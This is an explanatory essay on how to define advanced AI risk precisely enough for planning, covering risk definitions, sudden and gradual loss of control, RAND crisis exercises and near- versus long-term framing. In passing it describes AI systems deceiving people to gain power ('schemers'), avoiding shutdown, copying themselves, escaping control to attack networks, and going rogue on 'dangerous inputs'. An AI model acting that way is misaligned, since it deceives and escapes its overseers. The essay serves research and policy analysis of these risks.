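# Defining advanced AI risk so that strategy has a measurable target

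## What a definition of advanced AI risk must specify

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems will cause very large harms, or help people to cause them. These harms range from an engineered pandemic to human extinction. Legislators writing statutes, AI companies writing safety policies and forecasters estimating probabilities all need to specify which systems, harms and warning signs they mean, but much of the writing on the subject leaves this out. Chin (2025) complains in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in "comparatively vague" terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how current systems could come to threaten humanity.

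The word "risk" has a settled meaning in safety engineering. The international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the probability of a harm combined with the severity of that harm. Kaplan and Garrick defined it more fully in 1981 as a set of triples (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p is its likelihood, and x is its consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies this approach to AI and notes that other fields use the word differently. In finance, it may mean only uncertainty about returns.

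### The five parts

To be usable for planning, a definition of a risk must specify five things: the system, how that system could lead to harm, the harm and its size, the time period, and the observation that would show the harm is near or has happened.

Most arguments about terminology concern how to define the AI system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, sets the threshold at "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and there are many competing measures. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive domains, though some writers set a lower threshold, and the wording matters a good deal to legislators who want to ban it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term for AI agents that can generally outperform humans in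 cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is close to what OpenAI's charter calls AGI. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its design, as AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

The pathway is the chain of steps from a hazard (a potential source of harm) to the harm itself. A threat model describes that chain by stating who or what causes the harm, through what steps, and with what result. In cybersecurity the term implies an attacker, and Chin avoids it because some AI risks don't involve one. Most writers on AI safety use the term more loosely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists among its threat models both the use of AI to make bioweapons and a gradual ceding of human power to machines. AI companies have also partly adopted threat modeling. *Evaluating AI Providers'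 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company policy that pairs each catastrophic outcome with a threat scenario and the abilities a model would need to make that outcome possible, but recommends that the company publish the causal steps in more detail.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a harm above a stated size, usually measured in deaths or money. A safety framework hosted by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggests a threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, so the two death tolls differ roughly a thousandfold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Forecasters have had to define this more precisely to ask questions about it.

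A definition must specify the period over which risk is measured, which is easy to forget. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century, so two people who agree about the annual risk can quote very different numbers if neither states the period.

Finally, an operational definition must specify what observation would settle whether the event it defines has occurred. The largest harms are too severe to wait for, so people measure a proxy instead. Common proxies for danger include training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to make a model, and scores on tests of ability. Touzet and colleagues object that developers' published risk estimates mostly go no further than these proxies. They argue that a dangerous ability is a source of risk and a test score is an input to a risk estimate, which should itself be expressed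 in units of harm and likelihood.

### One sentence, two risks

"AI could take over" is a sentence that many people would accept as a statement of the risk. Chin describes two different dangers that would both fit it, sudden loss of control and gradual loss of control. With the blanks filled in, they look like this:

| Part | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| System | One superintelligent AI, after rapid self-improvement | Many AI systems with general abilities, none necessarily superintelligent |
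| Pathway | The AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, creates bioweapons and builds drones | Employers replace human labour with AI until most people have no way to earn a living |
| Harm | Human extinction | Lasting loss of human autonomy |
| Period | Within two years of the first AI that can do AI research unaided | Between now and 2060 |
| Observation | AI systems come close to automating AI research | Wages fall as a share of national income for ten years running |

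The systems, pathways and harms come from Chin, who took the bioweapons and drones from a work of fiction. Chin also gives automated research as an example of a stopping point. The periods and the wage measure are only illustrations.

The sudden and gradual versions of the risk call for different actions. For the sudden version, Chin proposes acting early, above all by halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Acting early is hard against the gradual version, because the hazard is generally capable AI, which most people want. The countermeasures therefore come later, and consist of managing how AI enters the economy and making sure that people's needs are met. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one source for the gradual version, argues that people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI, and calls for international coordination,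 comprehensive regulation and major changes in society. In that scenario, a rule that stops training at some level of ability might never take effect, while income support would be of little use against a superintelligence with bioweapons.

Chin's historical parallels suggest that even the words "sudden" and "gradual" need care. For the sudden case the parallel is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government that had little means of stopping them. For the gradual case it is the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded, all in under half an hour. The crash was quick; the spread of automated trading that made it possible had taken years. So a definition of gradual loss of control has to say whether its period covers the slow build-up or the collapse at the end. (The parallel is imperfect in the respect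 that matters most, since the market recovered. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, describes the process they predict as effectively irreversible.)

Chin observes that arguments for the sudden scenario typically leave out the physical steps by which everyone would die, and present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals. The recommended action is to avoid building such a system, or to make sure its goals are right first, and neither depends on whether the weapon is a virus or a drone. The gap in the pathway therefore matters far less for this strategy than it would for a strategy of defending against the weapon.

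"Loss of control" is a more technical term than "take over", but it is still ambiguous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies it whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which includes an AI that is merely erratic. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could lose control of the things they depend on, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper adds that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Depending on the definition,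 the number of loss-of-control events so far could be in the thousands or zero.

### A catalogue of definitions

The Institute for Law & AI's 2023 literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collects 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It distinguishes three purposes for defining these terms, without trying to find the correct definition. People who build AI want to agree on the boundaries and goals of their field. People who study its effects want a term that covers the developers and the social consequences as well as the technology. Regulators want to specify what a law covers.

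The review takes six criteria for regulators from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A legal definition should cover neither too much nor too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Another possible criterion is clarity in advance: a developer should be able to tell before releasing a model, and ideally before building it, whether the law applies. These criteria can conflict, as the review's historical examples show. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. The threshold was precise, but chips improved so fast that officials had to change it six times within a decade, and adversaries got the computing power they needed anyway. The Outer Space Treaty bans weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could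 send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. The Institute uses the term governance misspecification for cases like these, in which the term in a law is a proxy for the law's purpose but fails to match it.

The review sorts its terms into four groups, according to what each definition looks at.

Some definitions describe the form of the system, using terms such as AGI and superintelligence. These terms are familiar and let the public judge AI companies' stated goals. But they are hard to measure, and they encourage people to think of "real AGI" as always about to arrive while dangerous abilities appear in less general systems.

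Other definitions describe the technical route engineers might take to build advanced AI, such as whole-brain emulation (copying a brain in software) or training ever larger models. The review lists at least eleven proposed routes. These definitions stay close to actual research, but they stop applying when the research changes direction.

Terms that define AI by its social impact, such as "transformative AI," let people discuss consequences without first agreeing on how the AI will work. But it may be possible to apply these terms only after the impact has occurred.

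The last group focuses on critical capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, whether or not the system is general. The Institute thinks this may be the most promising approach for regulators. It admits that nobody can list every dangerous ability beforehand and many of the terms still lack a workable test.

The groups overlap more than the scheme suggests. "Frontier model" appears among the technical routes when it means a model trained with more than a given amount of computing, and among the critical capabilities when it means a model that could endanger public safety. AGI appears under both form and social impact. Most of the 101 definitions specify only the system, which is one of the five parts of a risk. A drafter who chooses one of these still has to specify the pathway, the harm, the period and the observation.

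### Why the same term can have several good definitions

The Institute's three purposes leave out forecasting, which has its own requirements for a definition. Transformative AI is a useful example because people have tried to use the concept for more than one purpose. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This loose definition is useful for research because it covers either one powerful system or many narrow ones and leaves open which kinds of transition count.

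A forecaster cannot score this definition, because two honest judges could look at the same year and disagree about whether the transition had come. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, proposed a firmer one: software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy, assuming people use it wherever doing so would be profitable. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post that compares the two definitions, notes that a growth measure plays down the other ways AI could transform the world, including human extinction. Because Cotra's definition assumes profitable use, growth figures alone would not show whether it had been met if people held the software back or used it for military ends. A forecasting question based on it would also need resolution criteria, written rules for how the question is settled, that name a statistic and a date.

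Neither wording would work in a statute. A company about to train a model cannot know how the model will affect world growth, so it could not tell whether a legal duty applied to it. By the time economists knew, the duty would come too late. Courts in many countries also interpret laws by the ordinary meaning of their words, and a judge may not understand "transformative" as Karnofsky does. A legislator can reasonably use a cruder criterion that a company can check beforehand, such as the amount of computation used in training, even though it will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Mistakes are also more serious in a statute. A poor research definition leads to some unproductive argument and a poor forecasting question goes unresolved, but a poor statutory definition imposes duties on the wrong companies or fails to impose them on the right ones.

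Definitions that differ for good reasons still cause confusion when they share a name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "systemic risks" as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from AI's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" as risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The report's glossary includes a warning about the difference, but an official who missed it and searched the report for "systemic risk" to find evidence on what the Act regulates would find evidence about something else.

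## Whether vague definitions damage strategy

People often use the same words for different risks, which is easy to show, but whether this damages strategy is harder to establish. Governments often pursue loosely defined aims and achieve some of them well enough. Critics of vague definitions therefore need to show that planners do worse without a stated threat than with one. Hardly anyone has tested this, so most critics argue from logic or from single cases.

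### The argument in steps

The argument is that unless the threat is stated, planners cannot rank possible measures, tell success from failure, or agree on when to act, and may not notice that they are disagreeing about different things. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

A funder might have to choose between screening orders for synthetic DNA, studying whether AI models hide their goals, and supporting the incomes of people whose jobs disappear. Each is a sensible response to a different threat, so the funder can't rank them until it decides which threats count and how much. Record (2003) made a similar complaint about the American war on terrorism, arguing in *Bounding the Global War on Terrorism* that the government had defined the war so broadly that it risked spreading scarce military resources "over too many ends".

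This is sound, but it requires less than it seems to. A planner needs a list of threats with rough weights, which is easier to get than agreement on a single threat. Some measures will also rank high whichever threat turns out to be real. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, report on a crisis exercise at RAND, an American policy research organisation, that shows both effects. Participants had to advise the President after a cyberattack of unknown origin killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If the attacker was an AI system that had escaped control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Nobody could do both. But participants also found measures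 that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. (They were short of facts about the attacker, not definitions, so the exercise shows that rankings depend on the threat without showing that loose wording spoils them.)

It is hard to dispute that a vague definition makes success difficult to tell from failure. In *Is this How to Win the “War on Terrorism”?*, written about thirteen years after the September 2001 attacks, Cronin argues that American strategy was fundamentally flawed because the country did not know what the end of the war would look like. The essay's editor adds that those years had been less bloody at home than the 1970s, and that leaders were reluctant to consider the implications of this success. The country had much of the result people wanted while its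 strategy was badly defined, and the government went on fighting.

Even a precise definition of the harm from advanced AI would help only a little in judging whether a policy works. Suppose a policy halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would then rise from about 90 per cent to 95 per cent, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the policy worked. Planners also need intermediate signs that would look different if the policy were failing.

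The claim about timing needs more evidence. People who have not named the observation that would make them act will probably argue about it when it comes, but they may argue even if they have named it beforehand. Smith and colleagues also doubt that the United States will deal with AGI mainly through policies made in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises and specific incidents. If they are right, a disaster would determine when to act, however much harm it did, and contingency plans would matter more than agreed thresholds.

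The best-supported harm is that vague definitions hide disagreement about what is being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of forecasting methods (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to affect society measurably. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the capability will exist, while economists forecast when it will change the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right, though they may argue for years without realising it. The policies that follow from their forecasts also have different deadlines. Safety measures have to track capability, because a dangerous ability can matter before many people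 have access to it, while employment policies can wait for signs in the labour market.

The same problem affects "takeoff", the usual word for how fast AI improves after reaching human level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it as the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls it slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures it by economic growth. He calls it slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it doubles in a single year, which would still be extremely fast by historical standards. Someone who hears that an expert expects a slow takeoff may therefore wrongly assume that it will take decades.

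The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Homeland Security* (2013) makes the general argument about a different field. It says that varied definitions and missions "may impede" a coherent national strategy for homeland security and "may hamper" oversight by Congress. Its analysts hedged both claims even though they had several successive strategy documents to compare.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

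The closest thing to direct evidence about AGI comes from another exercise in the RAND series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the same crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and participants discuss what the events mean for American security and recommend what the President should do.

In the first turn of the crisis, participants receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learn that a leading American AI company has asked for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. In both turns, participants have to decide whether to believe a technical claim about AGI without being given a definition of it.

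Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. People in the same room with the same briefing therefore recommended different policies partly because they defined AGI differently, which roughly fits the argument against vagueness.

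But the exercise is weak evidence that a shared definition would have helped. Exercises in the series last two hours and involve ten to 16 people, so the six runs had fewer than a hundred participants. Many of them may not be people who would make the decision in real life. In the four runs of the cyberattack exercise, 33 of the 50 participants were analysts from RAND and other organisations rather than current or former officials. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then identify the issues on which decisions seemed to depend. The finding is the analysts' informed interpretation of these discussions, and nobody measured the size of the effect.

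The exercise also had no controlled comparison. To test whether the definition matters, RAND would have to give some groups a precise definition of AGI, give other groups only the term, and compare how widely their recommendations varied. This looks feasible because Girven, describing the programme for RAND, counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. However, the programme's stated goal is to improve preparedness, not to test hypotheses.

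Without such a comparison, participants' preferred strategies could also be influencing their definitions. A participant who already wants to race China may prefer a definition on which AGI decides the race. And some of the differences that Predd and colleagues report would remain under any definition, because they are disagreements about priorities. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who emphasised safety were prepared to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

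Sarma and colleagues later described the result more strongly, writing that the exercises "demonstrated this dynamic directly" and that recommendations "varied dramatically" with participants' definitions and their beliefs about lead time. In their more modest published takeaways, Predd and colleagues call the recommendations "contingent" on judgements about time and give no measure of how much they varied.

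### What loose terms can hide

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has argued that the term "AI safety" hides several problems. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post, quotes a 2020 podcast in which Critch describes how people who cared about human extinction came to use "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. Critch had heard many people say that navigation in self-driving cars is "not really AI safety", even though that software can crash a car.

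Critch's more serious concern is with "alignment", which usually means getting one AI system to do what one person wants. Pollution shows why this might not be enough. Each driver benefits from driving, but everyone shares the damage, which can exceed the total benefit. Similarly, many AI systems that each serve their owners faithfully could interact to produce a disaster that no owner wanted. A planner who treats safety, alignment and the prevention of extinction as a single goal would fund work on individual systems and neglect the interactions between them. The blog post's author admits to this mistake, having assumed before hearing the interview that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. This is only one case, but in it, drawing a distinction exposed a hidden assumption.

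Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, makes a similar complaint about the word "schemer", which Joseph Carlsmith used in a long report on whether AI systems might deceive people to gain power. Barnett imagines a visitor from 2030 telling us that AI agents had turned out to be schemers by default. Most people would be alarmed, but much less so if the visitor then explained that these systems occasionally say things they do not believe in order to avoid a penalty, as people do at work. Barnett argues that Carlsmith's estimate of how likely training is to produce a schemer could refer to either case, so we cannot use it to judge how worried to be.

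Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Carlsmith does define a schemer, as an AI that tries to score well in training as a strategy for getting power. Barnett replied that this definition does not settle whether an ordinary person who feigns agreement to keep a job would count, or whether scheming is a matter of degree. Barnett has a point, because the definition does not specify how much deception is required, how often, or for how much power.

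*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that disagreement over what counts as AGI also makes safety concerns easy to dismiss, because the field seems unable to say what it is worried about. People then treat catastrophic risk as something that begins with a distant, theoretical machine. The article accepts that loss of control depends on AGI, but argues that many other serious risks don't. For example, a malicious expert would need only a model with strong biological abilities to develop a new bioweapon.

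Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that there is an opposite error, in which talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus and encourages policymakers to believe companies' promises. In one example, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, began an interview by discussing AI that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", moved through several weaker and stronger versions, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that this last description would cover a calculator. Company leaders' definitions also differ. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has proposed a system that can turn $100,000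 into $1 million. An official who hears both of them predict AGI might think they mean the same thing.

The Transformer article predicts that leaving AGI undefined will make people too dismissive, while Salvaggio expects it to make them too credulous. Both could be right about different audiences, because listeners can interpret a loose term to suit what they already believe. But neither article has evidence on how many policymakers make either mistake, so it is unclear which way vagueness pushes policy overall. With a precise definition, the field might lose some supporters as well as some critics.

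### A search for the threat models people use

If planners are working from different accounts of the danger, one remedy is to collect the accounts and compare them. The Existential Risk Observatory is doing this in *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with the research group MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The team is conducting a systematic review, searching the literature by rules it published beforehand, to find out what threat models of existential AI risk exist and what categories people have used to classify them. In later papers, it aims to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus among researchers.

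The team drew its initial documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. It then asked researchers to suggest anything missing, including blog posts and book chapters. Documents qualify if they propose or substantially develop either a threat model, with causal mechanisms and pathways, or a scheme for classifying threat models. The team is still screening candidates and has not published results. The project's motivating claim, that researchers, policymakers and safety teams "may be working with different or unexamined threat models", is therefore still a hypothesis.

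The review's results, once available, will answer only part of the question, because the review excludes documents that propose countermeasures but only assume a threat model. That exclusion is reasonable for a catalogue of threat models, but those are the documents in which an unstated threat would damage strategy. Finding out how common the problem is would require reading the strategies themselves and counting how many state the threat they are meant to address.

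Earlier reviews partly support the complaint about vague definitions. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* summarises a systematic review of writing on AGI risk that found unclear definitions, no standard terminology and limited modelling of the risks. Philosophical discussion was by far the most common method. However, *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, accompanied a threat model that the team had agreed on. The team wanted the model to generate and prioritise alignment research projects, and agreement on that was probably easier for a dozen colleagues than agreement on policy would be for a legislature.

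### The case for broad terms

Broad terms help people work together. Critch, who wants more precise language, is not sure that using "AI safety" as a euphemism was a mistake. Critch says that before 2018 it was hard to talk about bad outcomes from AI at all, and calls making safety a normal subject "a huge accomplishment". If the field had insisted on saying "extinction", it might have described the risk more clearly but attracted far fewer people.

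The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a more recent example from Washington, a meeting of policymakers, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, with experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions. They broadly agreed that increasingly capable and autonomous AI could pose significant risks to the economy, national security and global stability, even though timelines are uncertain and people dispute what AGI means. They thought these risks grow as systems gain abilities, rather than depending on a single milestone. The meeting is good evidence that people can start planning before everyone agrees on a definition of AGI. It is weaker evidence that they can plan without stating a threat, because the participants considered preparations for misuse, proliferation and loss of control, which at least name three broad threats.

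Agreement at this level also postpones the hard choices. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to unite polarised camps around two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions in which people live alongside AI and keep "meaningful agency", and a global security arrangement stable enough for them to build those conditions. Few people would object to either, but a supporter of faster development and a supporter of a pause would disagree about what "meaningful" requires.

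Another reply is that governments routinely plan for threats they don't fully understand. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for contingencies, such as a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 2001, without first agreeing on how likely they are. They recommend treating AGI similarly, as a set of plausible and demanding scenarios. Mitre and Predd take a similar view in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They call the threshold for AGI "potentially unknowable", but expect advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not a company crosses it.

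The defence analogy strongly supports planning under uncertainty, but it does much less to justify planning with vague terms. Military planners specify a scenario in detail even when they don't know how likely it is. They may have no idea how likely a blockade of Taiwan is, for example, and still know which ships it would involve and what the navy would have to do. Planning for AGI, by contrast, often assigns a probability or a date to an event that nobody has described. Homeland security is the better precedent for planning around an ill-defined threat, and its record is mixed, as the Congressional Research Service described.

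Defining a risk precisely early on can focus attention on the wrong thing, and this objection should worry drafters most. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined. A government that had carefully defined AGI and told its agencies to act when it appeared could miss an attack on a power grid assisted by a system that failed half the tests for AGI. Measurable targets also tend to distort the behaviour of the people they apply to. A definition can settle a political question without anyone noticing. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, argues that defining such risk by the loss of future value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. It also criticises threat-based models of risk as simplistic.

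The objection about values is a reason to choose definitions carefully and sometimes to narrow them. Critch, for example, would reserve "existential risk" for human extinction and use "societal-scale risk" for the other outcomes that people put under the same heading. It is easier to agree on whether extinction has happened than on which futures are as bad as extinction. The criticism of threat-based models is harder to answer with better wording, because if the danger comes from many small changes interacting, a list of individual threats may leave out the largest danger.

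### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Sarma and colleagues conclude that ambiguous definitions drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI, so better definitions could resolve only part of it. Much of the apparent conflict comes from people forecasting different things. In surveys, changing a question's wording can move the median forecast date by decades. But substantial disagreement remains when people share the same definitions and information. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

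They trace the remaining disagreement about timelines to three questions of fact. The first is whether scaling up current AI systems will be enough to reach AGI or whether new ideas will be needed. The second is how fast AGI would spread through the economy. The third is how fast AI would keep improving after it reached human level, and whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. People who agree on a definition can still disagree about all three.

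The finding deserves some caution because Sarma and colleagues reviewed published literature and collected no new data. Language models wrote most of the first draft, which the human authors then checked and revised. The paper does not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, and "some, but not all" could mean almost any share. Forecasting tournaments offer firmer support, because sceptical and concerned forecasters who answered the same precisely worded questions still disagreed widely after months of discussion.

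Sarma and colleagues also consider a more pessimistic possibility, that the field resembles what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic state, in which people do not yet share standards for what counts as evidence or which questions are the right ones. More data might then fail to settle the disputes, and a definition agreed today might need replacing after the next conceptual advance. That would be a reason to make definitions easy to revise and to state them explicitly, since unstated assumptions are hard to correct.

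People who agree on all the facts can still choose different strategies. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently, and the leader of an AI company faces different constraints from a research funder. If the participants in the Two Moonshots exercise had agreed on a definition of AGI, they might have seen how much of their argument was about the technology and how much was about China, but they would still have had to decide what to tell the President.

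## Choosing which AI to plan for

Before planners can rank threats, they have to decide which AI the threats come from. They can work on the safety of AI that engineers already know how to build, or prepare for a superintelligence that does not yet exist. Researchers can test their work on existing systems, but what they learn may not apply to much more capable ones. Work on superintelligence may address most of what is at stake, but researchers have no system to test it on yet and little to measure.

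### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

People often describe this as a choice between near-term and long-term AI. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) calls the two camps presentists and futurists. Many futurists reason that if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there could be far more of them than people alive today, so even a small chance that AI will kill everyone outweighs most current problems. Baum finds it ironic that the same principle of equality that makes people object to racial bias in criminal justice software also leads futurists to set that bias aside. Presentists prefer to focus on problems they can observe. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, for example, has compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

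Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four things that can vary separately, each by degree: how capable the AI is, how far in the future its effects fall, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Writers can switch between these without noticing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A harm that existing AI causes slowly, such as a lasting change in what people expect to keep private, fits neither label well. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this is why researchers have neglected such harms.

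This confusion has misdirected at least one public argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity because most experts in a survey did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, replied that Bostrom's case for concern had never assumed that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides disagreed about how important and tractable work on the problem was at the time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

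They also see a tension between wanting to work on extreme effects and wanting to work on well-understood ones, and suggest that this may be what divides the two camps. That tension would remain even if everyone stopped using the labels. A definition can at least keep the four things separate, by having one entry for how capable the AI is and another for when its effects occur.

### The case for starting with known methods

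In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described ways that machine learning systems could cause harm by accident. In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The paper addressed near-term systems, but Baum reports that Amodei considered the problems equally relevant to long-term AI, and that people in both camps praised it. Baum therefore treats it as a model of research that both can support. The praise shows that they agreed on the problems, but it is not evidence that a solution for a cleaning robot would work on a system that understands its overseers well enough to mislead them.

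Christiano made a more ambitious argument later that year. Engineers might build "prosaic" AGI, which would match human behaviour without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10 per cent. In that case researchers already know roughly what they will have to align, so they can't justify waiting until they see the problem to work on it. Building the system would teach them some engineering details, but probably nothing that made it much easier to align.

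Christiano gave a simple bound on how much productivity is lost by working on alignment before the AI's design is known. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on how engineers design the AI, and the most likely design has a 25 per cent chance of being the real one. Work aimed at that design has a one in four chance of being useful, so waiting until the design is known would make each hour of work at most four times as productive (one divided by the probability of the most likely design). Accepting that loss is much better than having no work done when the system arrives. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as valuable if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because a later arrival leaves time for many other people to contribute.

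Even a failed attempt to align prosaic AGI would be informative. Some researchers believed that nobody could align it, and Christiano thought strong evidence for this would be extremely important, because safety would then depend on getting developers to agree not to build or deploy it.

In 2022, Karnofsky applied similar reasoning to strategy and called it "nearcasting". This means trying to answer strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive soon, through methods like those AI companies already use, in a world otherwise much like the present. Karnofsky imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build such a system within about a year. Magma trains its AI mainly through human feedback on many kinds of tasks, and it can delay deployment by six to 24 months for safety. These details narrow the question to what Magma should do with the delay, which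 is much easier to answer than what humanity should do about AI at some unknown date.

Karnofsky chose this scenario mainly because a world in which AI arrives soon leaves the least time to react, so thinking in advance helps most there. Repeating the exercise every few years would also show how the advice changes as the technology does. Karnofsky admits that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and that the scenario implies a more abrupt change than is likely. The advice depends on how abrupt the change is. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two paths. AI might rapidly improve AI while the rest of the world stays much the same, or it might transform the economy first. On the first path, preparing to automate safety research is especially important. On the second, AI will already be a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build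 AGI, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry. Karnofsky's nearcast is a good guide only to the first path.

### The case for aiming at superintelligence

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, objects that an AI can be safe just because it is too weak to matter. Plenty of existing software is safe in that it won't destroy the world. He argues that the hard part is building an AI that is safe and also powerful enough to end the period in which someone else's AI might destroy the world.

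Soares counts an AGI as "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, which is a surprisingly low bar. Soares expects that a developer who met it would probably do so by keeping the system too weak to be useful. If the system were sufficiently powerful, the developer would have solved most of the alignment problem and could probably reduce the remaining risk without much difficulty.

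If a company's goal is "AI that passes our safety tests", it can reach the goal by building weaker AI or by testing only the abilities its current models have. It could report progress every year without getting closer to safe superintelligence. A safety target therefore has to state the level of ability at which the system must be safe.

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why good behaviour in weak systems might not last. It uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers most need their systems to behave well in those situations, but they cannot safely test this directly, because a failure could itself be the catastrophe. They have to infer what the AI would do from situations in which it could not get away with much. A weak system rarely meets a dangerous input, whereas a superintelligence might meet them constantly,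 so a long record of good behaviour by weak systems may include almost no dangerous inputs.

People who work on current models can share this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

Soares's position gives planners almost no way to measure progress. If success with weaker systems counts for little, a research programme could run for a decade with no sign of whether it was working. The position also assumes that the change from weak to powerful AI will be sharp enough to break methods that worked before. If ability grows in smaller steps, researchers may be able to identify failing methods at each step and fix them while the failures are still survivable.

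### Planning for society's defences

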